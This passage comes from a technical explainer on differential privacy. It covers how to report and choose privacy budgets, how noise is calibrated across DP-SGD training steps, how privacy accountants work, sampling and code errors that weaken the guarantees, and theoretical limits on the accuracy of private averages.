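For Gaussian noise, this curve touches the true one at only two points and lies below it everywhere else. At μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one of those points is at a false-positive rate of about five in ten million. At a more ordinary rate of 1%, the pair alone implies that the attacker can catch at most about 80% of members, while the true limit is 9.2%.

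Gomez and colleagues show the same effect in a published training run of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with a nominal ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 10% false-positive rate, the (ε, δ) pair alone limits an attack's true-positive rate only to 99.95%, which would make the guarantee almost meaningless. The full trade-off curve limits it to 61%.

(ε, δ) pairs with different δ are also hard to compare. Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, while noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, so the second is more private despite its larger ε. Developers usually set δ according to the size of the dataset, so a reader who compares only ε across papers can easily misjudge which computation is more private.

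To measure how much a summary loses, Gomez and colleagues use a quantity called regret. Let f be the exact trade-off curve and g the curve that the reported guarantee implies. The regret is the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) for every α.

Regret is how far the exact curve must move both left and down before it lies entirely on or below the reported one. In the CIFAR-10 run, the exact curve passes through the point where both error rates are about 22%, while the curve for the (ε, δ) pair runs close to zero. The pair has a regret of 21.7%, compared with 0.1% for μ = 1.57. Two other common summaries, Rényi and zero-concentrated differential privacy, do about as badly as the pair, with regrets of 20.8% and 21.8%.

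An attack's advantage is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If the regret is below 1%, the reported guarantee overstates the best attack's advantage by at most two percentage points. Gomez and colleagues treat μ as an essentially complete description in that case. In their tests of DP-SGD, the regret fell below 1% when the noise multiplier was at least 2 and training ran for at least 400 steps.

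Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, proposes keeping (ε, δ) as the common format for reports. Developers could use tighter measures internally and convert at the end, since every variant converts to (ε, δ) and only the order of magnitude of ε matters much. The pair loses no information if readers know that the noise is Gaussian, because they can then solve for μ. But a reader who does not do this calculation could mistake a 61% limit for a 99.95% one, and reporting μ as well takes almost no extra effort.

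### Where μ fits badly

Some methods have trade-off curves of a different shape. One is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965 for sensitive yes-or-no questions. In a version with two coin flips, the respondent answers truthfully if the first coin lands heads and otherwise answers yes or no according to the second coin. The answer is true 75% of the time, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

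The smallest valid μ for this survey is 1.35. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can correctly identify only 3% of those whose true answer is yes, but μ = 1.35 would permit 16%. In Gomez and colleagues' own example of randomised response, the regret of reporting μ is 5.8%. For Laplace noise, μ also does slightly worse than ε, with a regret of 3.7% against 3.4%.

Other methods have no finite μ. An attacker facing G_μ can never identify a member without risking a false positive, so no finite μ covers a method that sometimes reveals a member with certainty. Examples are the truncated Laplace mechanism in the previous section and a computation that publishes everything with probability δ. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a finite μ exists only if δ(ε) falls at least as fast as e^(−cε²), for some positive constant c, as ε grows,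 a condition that every method with δ = 0 meets.

For some methods, nobody has worked out the curve. For example, there is no general formula for the curve of the noisy vote in PATE. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise developers to report the tightest guarantee they have.

### Conventions and official guidance

Deciding whether μ = 1 is acceptable takes a further judgment. Most existing advice concerns ε, and much of it rests on convention. Ponomareva and colleagues sort machine-learning models into tiers by ε and urge developers to choose the lowest tier they can achieve. They call the guarantee strong at ε ≤ 1 and reasonable at ε ≤ 10, a limit they describe as "currently undocumented but still widely used". Above 10, they want further evidence, such as tests with real attacks. Their tiers assume that the privacy unit is a whole user, or that each user contributes at most one example.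 *How to DP-fy Your Data* repeats the tiers for synthetic data and calls a guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own.

The middle tier is very wide, running from μ = 0.27 to μ = 2 for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can identify 2% of members when μ = 0.27 and 37% when μ = 2. Dong and colleagues were stricter. They considered μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 "basically non-private", because at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both error rates down to 7%. On their scale, ε = 10 (μ = 2) is well past borderline.

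Experts also disagreed in interviews for *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025): five favoured an ε of 4 or less, two accepted values up to 10, and one accepted 20 for high-dimensional data. They agreed that the choice should depend on context.

Official guidance leaves the question open too. NIST's draft guidelines (December 2023) said that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They added that many deployments used values between 1 and 20, that the larger of these did not always protect people in experiments, and that the effect depended heavily on the situation. NIST published the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), in March 2025. According to a vendor's summary, Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the final text warns that values above about 10 may not give meaningful protection,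 especially to outliers, and still treats the choice of ε as an open research question.

With no agreed standard, engineers copy one another's parameter choices. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, report that the few published values of ε are becoming de facto benchmarks. They propose a public registry, hosted by NIST, that would record each deployment's ε and other details.

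### Starting from the harm

An organisation can instead decide how much an attacker may learn and work back to the noise. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, start from a limit on the odds that an attacker could assign to a sensitive fact after seeing the release, and convert that limit to ε. The simplest version of the calculation uses the fact that, when δ = 0, the output can multiply the attacker's odds that a person is in the data by at most e^ε. Suppose the attacker starts with a 10% suspicion, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the organisation will let that suspicion rise to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the odds may triple, so ε can be at most ln 3, or 1.1. At ε = 7, by contrast, a 10% suspicion could grow to over 99%, as Desfontaines points out in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*

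For Gaussian noise there is a more direct method, which avoids ε altogether. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, set the noise from a tolerated attack rate. The organisation picks a false-positive rate α and the largest true-positive rate t it will accept there, and a program searches for the smallest noise that meets the limit. For a single Gaussian release, the formula for G_μ gives the answer at once:

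μ = Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(α).

Suppose we want an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate to identify at most 10% of members. This limit gives μ = 1.04, so σ = 0.96Δ. The usual method instead finds an ε that guarantees the same limit, then calibrates the noise to that ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the straight-line curve for the (ε, δ) pair requires ε = 2.3, which gives σ = 1.76Δ. This is 1.8 times as much noise for the same stated protection, because the (ε, δ) pair describes Gaussian noise badly.

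In their experiments, Kulynych and colleagues needed as little as half the noise that the usual method adds. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, this raised accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points at the same attack risk. Only an organisation that would otherwise have set its noise using the pessimistic limits implied by the pair (ε, δ) gets this benefit. The direct method gives exactly the amount of privacy requested, which is less than an organisation would get by simply picking ε = 2.3.

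Many authors summarise risk as the attacker's overall accuracy, but Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting the noise by accuracy alone can increase the danger at low false-positive rates. For example, ε = 1 with δ = 0 limits an attacker to 73% accuracy. Gaussian noise that just meets this limit has μ = 1.23, and an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate could correctly identify 14% of members. Gaussian noise set for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would hold that figure to 2%. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend fixing both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

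### The rule μ ≈ ε/5

Organisations that already have a policy on ε may want to know which μ corresponds to it. For each ε with δ = 0, Kulynych and Honkela found the μ that gives the best attacker the same success as under that ε. They measured success in three ways.

One measure is the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. When δ = 0, this ratio is at most e^ε, and the value of μ that gives the same maximum at a small false-positive rate α is μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε α) − Φ⁻¹(α). For ε = 1, this gives 0.40 at α = 1% and 0.23 at α = 0.001%.

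Another way to match μ to ε is by the attacker's precision, the share of accusations that are correct when members and non-members are equally common. If the attacker must find a fraction r of the members, the matching value is μ = Φ⁻¹(r) − Φ⁻¹(e^(−ε) r). For ε = 1, μ falls from 0.35 at r = 1% to 0.22 at r = 0.001%.

The remaining measure is the standard conversion at a fixed δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives μ = 0.27. All these values lie between roughly ε/5 and ε/2.5. Kulynych and Honkela recommend ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and suggest ε/3 when an organisation can ignore very unlikely events.

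The rule converts an existing judgement about ε into one about μ, but it gives no new reason to think that the judgement was right. The common advice that ε ≤ 1 is strong becomes μ ≤ 0.2. The rule is less informative when ε is large. Kulynych and Honkela tabulated ε only up to 2, and above that, different measures give very different values of μ. At ε = 10, the rule gives μ = 2, but matching the ratio at a 1% false-positive rate would give about 6.2, because a guarantee of ε = 10 with δ = 0 hardly restricts an attacker at that rate.

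### Does a large ε protect anyone?

Much of the disagreement about acceptable values comes from the gap between worst-case bounds and how well attacks work in experiments. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* that at ε = 7 the worst-case bound allows an attacker to be right 99.9% of the time. Yet earlier experiments had found that models trained with ε of 8 or more resisted the best known attacks.

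For Gaussian noise, part of this gap comes from describing the risk with ε. The 99.9% figure is for the least private method that ε = 7 permits. Gaussian noise with ε = 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a μ of about 1.5. Starting from even odds, the best attack on it is right about 77% of the time, which is still a substantial leak.

Lowy and colleagues attribute the rest to what attackers know. They considered an attacker who knows only a pool of 2n people, a random half of whom are in the dataset, rather than the worst-case attacker, who knows every record but one. They applied this to the exponential mechanism, which picks an option from a list at random, favouring those with better scores. For some populations, a guarantee of ε = 7.5 against the worst-case attacker became 0.1 against the less informed one, who could then correctly guess whether someone was in the dataset at most 52.5% of the time.

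This result is least reassuring for people with unusual records, who may need protection most. Their records are easier to detect, so the benefit shrank in the simulations as the data became more spread out. The weaker guarantee also holds only while the attacker's knowledge of the data is limited. Lowy and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy this guarantee without being differentially private at any finite ε, so such an algorithm might offer no protection against someone who later obtains most of the records. The worst-case bounds are nearly tight. According to Kulynych and colleagues, tests in which the attacker may choose the entire training set come close to the limits that privacy accountants compute.

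The experimental results are also mixed. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that inspects a model's internal workings on models trained with several values of ε. It concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted" and that only a sufficiently small one may be effective. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work, and someone may later develop a better one.

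Cyffers defends large values with an example about emojis. Suppose a phone uses a form of randomised response to report a user's favourite out of 3,790 emojis, and the report is correct 75% of the time. Answers in the coin-flip survey are correct just as often, but ε is 9.3 here instead of 1.1. The user can still plausibly deny the answer. But the comparison leaves out how much the attacker gains. A blind guess is right half the time in the survey and 0.03% of the time with emojis, and seeing the response raises either figure to 75%, so the large ε correctly reflects how much more the emoji report reveals.

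Cyffers argues more convincingly that the privacy unit and the trust model deserve more scrutiny than the exact value of ε. In federated learning, where many devices train a model together, n participants can each add noise that gives a local guarantee of ε. If developers assume the server can be trusted and analyze only the combined result, the same noise gives a guarantee of about ε/√n. With 10,000 participants, ε = 100 becomes ε = 1 with no additional noise. Pressure to report small values can therefore push developers towards weaker definitions of what they protect.

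Desfontaines suggests that a developer who cannot reach a small ε first tighten the accounting, then calculate the guarantee for smaller units, such as a single hospital visit, and then commission realistic attacks. If ε is still large, Desfontaines would deploy the system anyway, since the usual alternative is an ad hoc anonymisation method with no limit on the privacy loss: "I'd rather have a large privacy budget than an infinite one!" *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) instead criticises "unreasonably high" budgets and cites a 2011 recommendation by Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, to keep ε at 1 or below. The argument for a large budget is convincing when the data would be released regardless, but much weaker when the organisation could keep the data private or when it advertises the result as anonymous.

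## How is the noise set over many releases or training steps?

A target μ has to cover everything the data holder releases from the same data, which is usually more than one result. Training a model, for example, involves thousands of noisy gradients, and each reveals a little about the people in the training data. The noise in each release must be large enough to keep the combined privacy loss within the target.

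### Adding up Gaussian releases

Suppose the hospital publishes k averages of its patients' data, each with its own independent Gaussian noise. An attacker can divide each result by its noise scale and join the results into one long vector, so that the noise in every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Alice's record moves the part from release i by at most μᵢ = Δᵢ/σᵢ. By Pythagoras's theorem, it moves the whole vector by at most

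μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²).

Together, the releases are as private as a single Gaussian release with that μ. Dong and colleagues proved that the formula still holds when an analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, as long as each release keeps to a μᵢ the data holder set in advance.

If all k releases have the same sensitivity and noise, the total μ is √k · Δ/σ, so each release needs √k times the noise that a single release would need for the same target. In the hospital example, where each average has sensitivity 0.002, a target of μ = 0.5 requires σ = 0.004 for one average and σ = 0.04 for each of a hundred. The simplest composition rule, which adds up the ε and δ values, would require more than nine times as much noise. The same target corresponds to ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so each of the hundred averages would get ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁷, for which the exact condition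 gives σ = 0.38.

The hospital can also give important results a larger share of the budget. If it publishes ten averages with a total of μ = 0.5, an equal split gives each one μ = 0.158 and σ = 0.0126. If one main average gets μ = 0.4 instead, that leaves √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 for the other nine, or 0.3/√9 = 0.1 each. The noise on the main average falls to σ = 0.005, and the noise on the others rises to σ = 0.02. The main average is then only 25% noisier than if the hospital had published nothing else.

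### DP-SGD, step by step

DP-SGD is a long sequence of such releases. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google brought it to deep learning in 2016, building on earlier work with noisy gradients. Each of its T steps works as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each of the n training examples independently with probability q, the sampling rate.
2. Compute the gradient for each example in the batch separately, and clip it to length C.
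3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size qn, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the model's parameters θ.

As a formula, with gᵢ for the gradient of example i, the update is

θ ← θ − (η/qn) · ( Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

Here σ is the noise multiplier, the noise scale divided by the clipping limit C. Adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most C, so a step that used the whole dataset would have μ = 1/σ, and T such steps would have μ = √T/σ. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient, although developers usually publish only the final model. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same guarantee covers Adam, a popular training method that adjusts its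 steps using past gradients, because Adam uses the data only through the noisy gradients.

### Why random batches help

A step reveals nothing about Alice if her example is not in the batch. The attacker does not know which examples the program drew, so any given output might have come from a batch without her. Let P_in be the probability of some set of outputs when Alice is in the batch, and P_out the probability when she is not. With her record in the dataset, the overall probability is q·P_in + (1 − q)·P_out. If a step on the full dataset would be (ε, δ)-differentially private, then P_in is at most e^ε · P_out + δ, and the overall probability is at most

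(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P_out + qδ.

For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, sampling reduces the step's ε to 0.017 and its δ by a factor of a hundred. This works only if the batches stay secret.

Over many steps, Bu and colleagues give the approximation

μ ≈ q √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula comes from the variance of the privacy loss. Let r be how many times more likely an output is with Alice's gradient in the sum than without it. The loss from one sampled step is ln(1 + q(r − 1)), or roughly q(r − 1) when q is small. If Alice is absent from the data, r has variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the total loss over T steps has variance of about q²T(e^(1/σ²) − 1). By the central limit theorem, this total should be close to normal when T is large. The loss from a single Gaussian release is also normal, with variance μ², and setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

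When σ is well above 1, the formula simplifies to μ ≈ q√T/σ, so halving the sampling rate allows half the noise multiplier for the same μ and T. But the average gradient is just as noisy, because the noise is divided by the batch size, which has also halved. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of σC/(qn), or about C√T/(μn), which doesn't depend on the batch size. Sampling therefore mostly saves computation in this range. When σ is below 1, sampling also protects privacy much less than the simplified formula predicts. At σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a μ 3.7 times as large as q√T/σ.

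### Privacy accountants

A privacy accountant computes the guarantee from q, σ and T. The crudest methods use only the ε and δ of each step. Adding them up makes the total ε grow in proportion to the number of steps. A better rule from 2010, known as advanced composition, gives k releases a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of a total δ of kδ + δ′, where the developer chooses δ′. When ε is small, this grows roughly like √k. It is still loose for Gaussian noise, because a single (ε, δ) pair describes each step badly.

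Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant together with their version of DP-SGD, and other researchers later generalised it as Rényi differential privacy. It follows averages of exponentials of the privacy loss L. For a number t above 1, let R(t) be the logarithm of the average of e^((t−1)L) for one step, divided by t − 1. These quantities add up over steps, and a standard bound on tail probabilities then gives

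ε = T · R(t) + ln(1/δ)/(t − 1).

The accountant computes ε for many values of t and keeps the smallest. This takes no longer for a million steps than for ten, and the result is always valid but always higher than the exact value. For one Gaussian release with μ = 1, where R(t) = t/2, the method gives ε = 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the exact value is 4.4. Better conversion formulas reduce the gap but don't eliminate it.

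The tightest accountants keep the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Because the losses from successive steps add, the distribution of their total is a convolution, which can be computed quickly with a fast Fourier transform. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, built an early version that works for DP-SGD. This method has to round the losses to a grid. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, shifted the rounded losses to keep their average correct, so most of the rounding errors cancel over many steps. This allows a much coarser grid, and their program ran about 100 times faster than its predecessor at the same accuracy. It also computes both lower and upper bounds on ε, which show how much error could remain. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes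 another precise method, the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the loss distribution before applying the central limit theorem.

The choice of accountant can substantially change the computed ε. In one example from *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), with σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps, q = 1/10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Rényi accountant gives ε = 3.43 and the privacy loss distribution gives 1.96. Gopi and colleagues note that reducing the computed ε from 2 to 1 can let a developer make four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget.

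### From a target to a noise multiplier

The CIFAR-10 run with a nominal ε of 8 shows how the numbers fit together. It had a noise multiplier of 9.4, 2,000 steps and an expected batch of 16,384 out of 50,000 images, so q was about 0.33. Without random sampling, μ would be √2,000/9.4 = 4.76. With sampling, the central-limit formula gives

0.33 × √(2,000 × 0.01138) = 1.57,

where 0.01138 is e^(1/9.4²) − 1. At the unrounded sampling rate of 0.32768, it gives 1.56. Gomez and colleagues obtained their figure of 1.57 from the full trade-off curve, which they computed with a numerical accountant. The formula works well here because the noise multiplier is large and each image appears in hundreds of batches. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 1.57 corresponds to an ε of about 7.4, slightly better than the nominal figure.

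A developer usually starts from the target and needs σ. Solving the formula for σ gives

σ ≈ 1/√(ln(1 + μ²/(q²T))),

which returns 9.4 for this run. If the target is an ε and a δ, the developer first converts them to μ. The answer is only an estimate, so a program should finish with a numerical accountant. More noise always lowers the computed loss, so the program can use the same search as for a single release. Any change to the batch size or the number of steps calls for a new search. Training for twice as long at the same target, for example, would raise σ from 9.4 to about 13.3.

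### Where the central-limit formula fails

The formula had strong support in 2021. In *Rejoinder* (2021), its supporters Dong, Roth and Su were pleased to quote Borja Balle, co-author of the exact condition for a single release, recommending that practitioners adopt this kind of accounting for DP-SGD. The formula also gives a smaller privacy loss than the moments accountant. For a classifier of handwritten digits that Bu and colleagues trained with σ = 0.7 for 45 passes over the data, the formula gave ε = 5.07 and the moments accountant gave 7.10.

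Some of that difference may come from error in the formula. Gopi and colleagues compared accountants at q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and found that the Rényi accountant significantly overstated ε while the central-limit formula significantly understated it. Overstating ε sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily, but understating it means the developer publishes a false privacy guarantee.

A simple attack shows how far off the formula can be. After 2,000 steps at these settings, it gives μ = 0.087, or ε = 0.38. In the worst case, the other records contribute nothing in the direction of Alice's gradient. Measured in that direction and in units of the noise scale, each noisy sum is then centred at 1.25 if she is in the batch and at 0 otherwise. The attacker decides that her record was used if any of the 2,000 sums exceeds 6.25. The chance of this is about 4.1 in ten million if her record is not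 in the data and 9.8 in ten million if it is. The definition of differential privacy requires

9.8 × 10⁻⁷ ≤ e^ε · 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷,

so ε must be at least 0.76, twice what the formula gives.

The central limit theorem describes the bulk of a distribution, but a δ of 10⁻⁷ depends on the far tail. Alice's example also enters only about two of the 2,000 batches, so one unusual step can dominate her total privacy loss. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) notes that the known error bounds for the normal approximation are too weak to prove a composition theorem, so it bounds the tail with exponential moments, as the moments accountant does. A developer can still report μ if they compute it from a numerical trade-off curve, as Gomez and colleagues did.

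### Shuffled data, independent sampling on paper

Even an exact accountant gives a wrong answer if the training program samples examples differently from how the analysis assumes. The analysis above assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program draws each example independently at every step, but most training software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis", and many developers have since done the same.

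In an example from Chua and colleagues with σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for a single pass over shuffled data. Without shuffling, each record would affect exactly one step, and the whole run would amount to one Gaussian release with μ = 1/0.5 = 2, for which ε is 11.0. Shuffling therefore gives almost no extra protection. At σ = 1.3, the gap is still more than eightfold, with ε below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

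The leak comes partly from the batches that Alice is not in. Shuffling puts her in exactly one batch per pass, and every batch has the same size. An attacker who knows the other records can therefore recognise batches made up only of those records and narrow down which batch contains hers. Under Poisson sampling, the other batches don't help the attacker find her record, because each draw is independent. At a large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, but that is little help to a developer who has reported an ε of 2.

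Developers shuffle because fetching random examples is slow when the dataset does not fit in memory, and because some hardware and software need batches of a fixed size. In *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers extended the result to several passes over the data and showed how to run Poisson sampling on large datasets with massively parallel computation. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), an audit of DP-SGD, reports that leading implementations often shuffle while claiming the Poisson guarantee, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) still describes shuffling as the choice of many large-scale implementations.

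Theorists are now trying to analyse sampling schemes closer to the ones developers use. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives tight formulas for a scheme that assigns examples to steps at random, instead of drawing a fresh sample at each step as Poisson sampling does. The paper calls Poisson sampling "analytically convenient but practically uncommon".

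### Noise correlated across steps

In 2021 Peter Kairouz and colleagues proposed another solution, a training method that needs neither random sampling nor shuffling because the noise at one step partly cancels the noise from earlier steps. With a constant learning rate, the parameters after t steps depend on the sum of all the gradients so far, so the noise in this running sum is what matters.

If each example appears once in a pass of 1,024 steps and C = 1, independent noise needs a scale of 1/μ at each step. After 1,024 steps, the noise in the running sum is √1,024/μ, or 32/μ. The program can instead add noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 steps. Each example falls in 11 of these blocks, so each block sum needs noise of √11/μ, or about 3.3/μ. The program can build any running sum from at most 10 blocks, so the noise in a running sum is at most √10 × 3.3/μ, or about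 10.5/μ. This is about a third of the 32/μ from independent noise, and the advantage grows with the number of steps.

The noise in successive updates is correlated because successive running sums share most of their blocks. Later methods choose the correlations by numerical optimisation rather than using fixed blocks. The guarantee holds for any order of the data, and Gomez and colleagues note that such methods need no special accountant because they are plain Gaussian releases. The accounting gets harder when examples return in later passes, because an example that enters the same block twice can double the block's sensitivity. The program therefore has to control how often examples return. A developer who can draw secret random batches may still do better with independent noise, because sampling then reduces the noise each step needs.

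### Errors in the code

Software can also use the wrong sensitivity. A program that assumes half the true sensitivity adds half the noise it should, which doubles μ. Confusing the conventions for neighbouring datasets can easily cause this error, because replacing an example can move the sum of clipped gradients twice as far as removing one. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (2024) uses the replacement convention and therefore applies a separate analysis to DP-SGD.

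Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected their privacy guarantees. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the outputs of its noisy steps. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, replays the recorded outputs, and measures the distance between the two runs' inputs to each noisy step. If the distance exceeds the program's declared sensitivity, the tool has found an error and its location. Ordinary statistical audits treat the program as a black box, so they need many runs and cannot show which component is at fault.

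Dividing by the batch size, the last step of DP-SGD, can leak private information. When neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, the size of the dataset is itself private. If the program computes the expected batch size qn from the real n, removing Alice changes the divisor, and so changes the scale of the noise in every coordinate. In a dataset of 50,000 records, the change is only 0.002%. But 2,000 steps on a model with a million parameters give the attacker two billion noisy numbers. An attacker who can subtract the gradients can use these numbers to estimate the noise scale with a standard error of about 0.0016%. The change is about 1.3 times that error, so the leak has a μ of about 1.3, nearly as large as the 1.57 of the CIFAR-10 run.

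Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this leak grows with the number of parameters. In some of their examples, an attacker who misses half the members has a false-positive rate below 20%, although the standard analysis puts it above 40%. They also audited single training steps in four implementations, and all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The audits don't show how much deployed models leak, because they used small datasets; tests at realistic sizes would take too much computation. Wang and colleagues also found that successive versions of Opacus have divided by the actual batch size, the expected size and, most recently, the expected size rounded down. The leak through n disappears if the developer divides by a constant chosen independently of the data, or treats the dataset's size as public.

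### Tuning on the private data

A correct σ covers only the training run for which the developer computed it. Developers usually train many times to find a good learning rate, clipping limit or batch size, and each run on the private data is another release. If 20 runs each have μ = 0.5, they compose to a total μ of √20 × 0.5 = 2.2. This total applies even if the developer publishes only the best model, because the choice depends on all 20 runs. For example, if Alice's unusual record makes training fail at one learning rate, the developer's choice of a different rate reveals something about her. Scores computed on private validation data are also releases and need their own noise.

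The composed total is a safe upper limit on the privacy loss from tuning. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 that the loss can be much lower if a developer draws the number of trials at random and releases only the best result. Tuning on public data adds no privacy loss, though the best settings for that data may not suit the private data.

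## What accuracy loss does theory say is unavoidable?

A developer's choice of target μ, and how they divide it among the releases, determine the noise scale and the resulting loss of accuracy. Even without noise, a dataset is usually a sample from a larger population, so its exact average differs somewhat from the population's. The loss from privacy matters little when the noise is small compared with this sampling error.

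### The error of a private average

Take n vectors of length 1 with d coordinates each. As in the hospital example, their average has sensitivity 2/n, so a target of μ requires σ = 2/(nμ) in every coordinate. Over d coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about

√d · σ = 2√d/(nμ).

The sampling error has a length of at most about 1/√n. The noise shrinks faster than this as n grows, and the two are equal at

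n = 4d/μ².

With μ = 1 and d = 768, the vector length in the standard version of BERT, the break-even point is 3,072 records. The table shows both errors above and below that point. Its last column gives the number of records whose exact average would be as accurate as the noisy one.

| Records | Sampling error | Length of the noise | Equivalent records without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 246 |
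| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1,536 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 7,650 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00055 | 97,020 |

With a thousand records, the privacy noise reduces accuracy as much as discarding three quarters of the data would, but with a hundred thousand the equivalent loss is 3%. A stricter target raises the break-even point, where noise and sampling error are equal, to 76,800 records at μ = 0.2. The break-even point also rises when the vectors resemble one another, because the sampling error is then smaller. If the population average has length 0.9, noise dominates up to about 16,000 records at the original target. The next section covers noise added to a single person's vector, which averaging does not reduce.

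### Why a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid it

The factor √d comes from adding noise to every coordinate, and in general no private method can avoid it. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) proved this in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*. They considered records with d yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that estimates the share of "yes" for every attribute to within 1/3. Without privacy, a random sample of about log d records is enough. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the algorithm needs at least about √d records, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million attributes, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

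Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, added the exact dependence on δ. If the attributes are coded as +1 and −1 and the average error per attribute is at most α, then

n ≥ c · √(d ln(1/δ))/(αε)

for some constant c. The result assumes that α is at most 1/10, that ε is below a constant, and that δ is somewhat smaller than 1/n but not exponentially small in n. Gaussian noise achieves the same rate, so no private algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor on every dataset. With δ = 0, the requirement rises from √d to d.

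The proof turns an accurate answer into an attack by using fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed to catch pirates. A publisher hides a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each copy of a film. Pirates can compare their copies and mix them, but wherever all their codewords have the same bit, the mixed copy has it too. With a good code, the publisher can trace any such mixture to at least one of the pirates and will almost never accuse an innocent customer.

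Suppose the n records are n codewords, with one attribute per bit. If every record has a "yes" for an attribute, the true share is 1, and an estimate within 1/3 of it still rounds to "yes". The rounded estimates therefore look like a pirated copy, and the tracing procedure can use them to name someone in the dataset. It must name at least one member, say Alice, with a probability of roughly 1/n or more. Without her record, Alice is an innocent customer, and the procedure has a negligible chance of naming her. Differential privacy forbids so large a difference when δ is far below 1/n. Good codes need only about n² bits, so an algorithm cannot be both accurate and private when d is much larger than n². The simple membership attack on the hospital's average starts to work at the same point.

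To bring δ into the bound, Steinke and Ullman copy each record k times before running the private algorithm. Changing one person's data now changes k records, which weakens the guarantee from ε to kε. The weaker guarantee still rules out tracing as long as k is at most about ln(1/δ)/ε. The tracing argument then applies to only n/k different people, which makes the bound on n stricter.

These are worst-case results with unspecified constants, so they do not prove that 3,072 is the lowest possible break-even point. But Bun and colleagues proved a similar bound for random samples from populations with independent attributes, so the hard cases are not all contrived.

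Gaussian noise is also slightly suboptimal when the aim is to keep the largest error small, rather than the average. Among a million independent draws, the largest is usually about 5σ. Steinke and Ullman give an algorithm that finds the few coordinates with unusually large errors and corrects them. This reduces a factor in the required number of records from √(log d) to √(log log d).

### From averages to trained models

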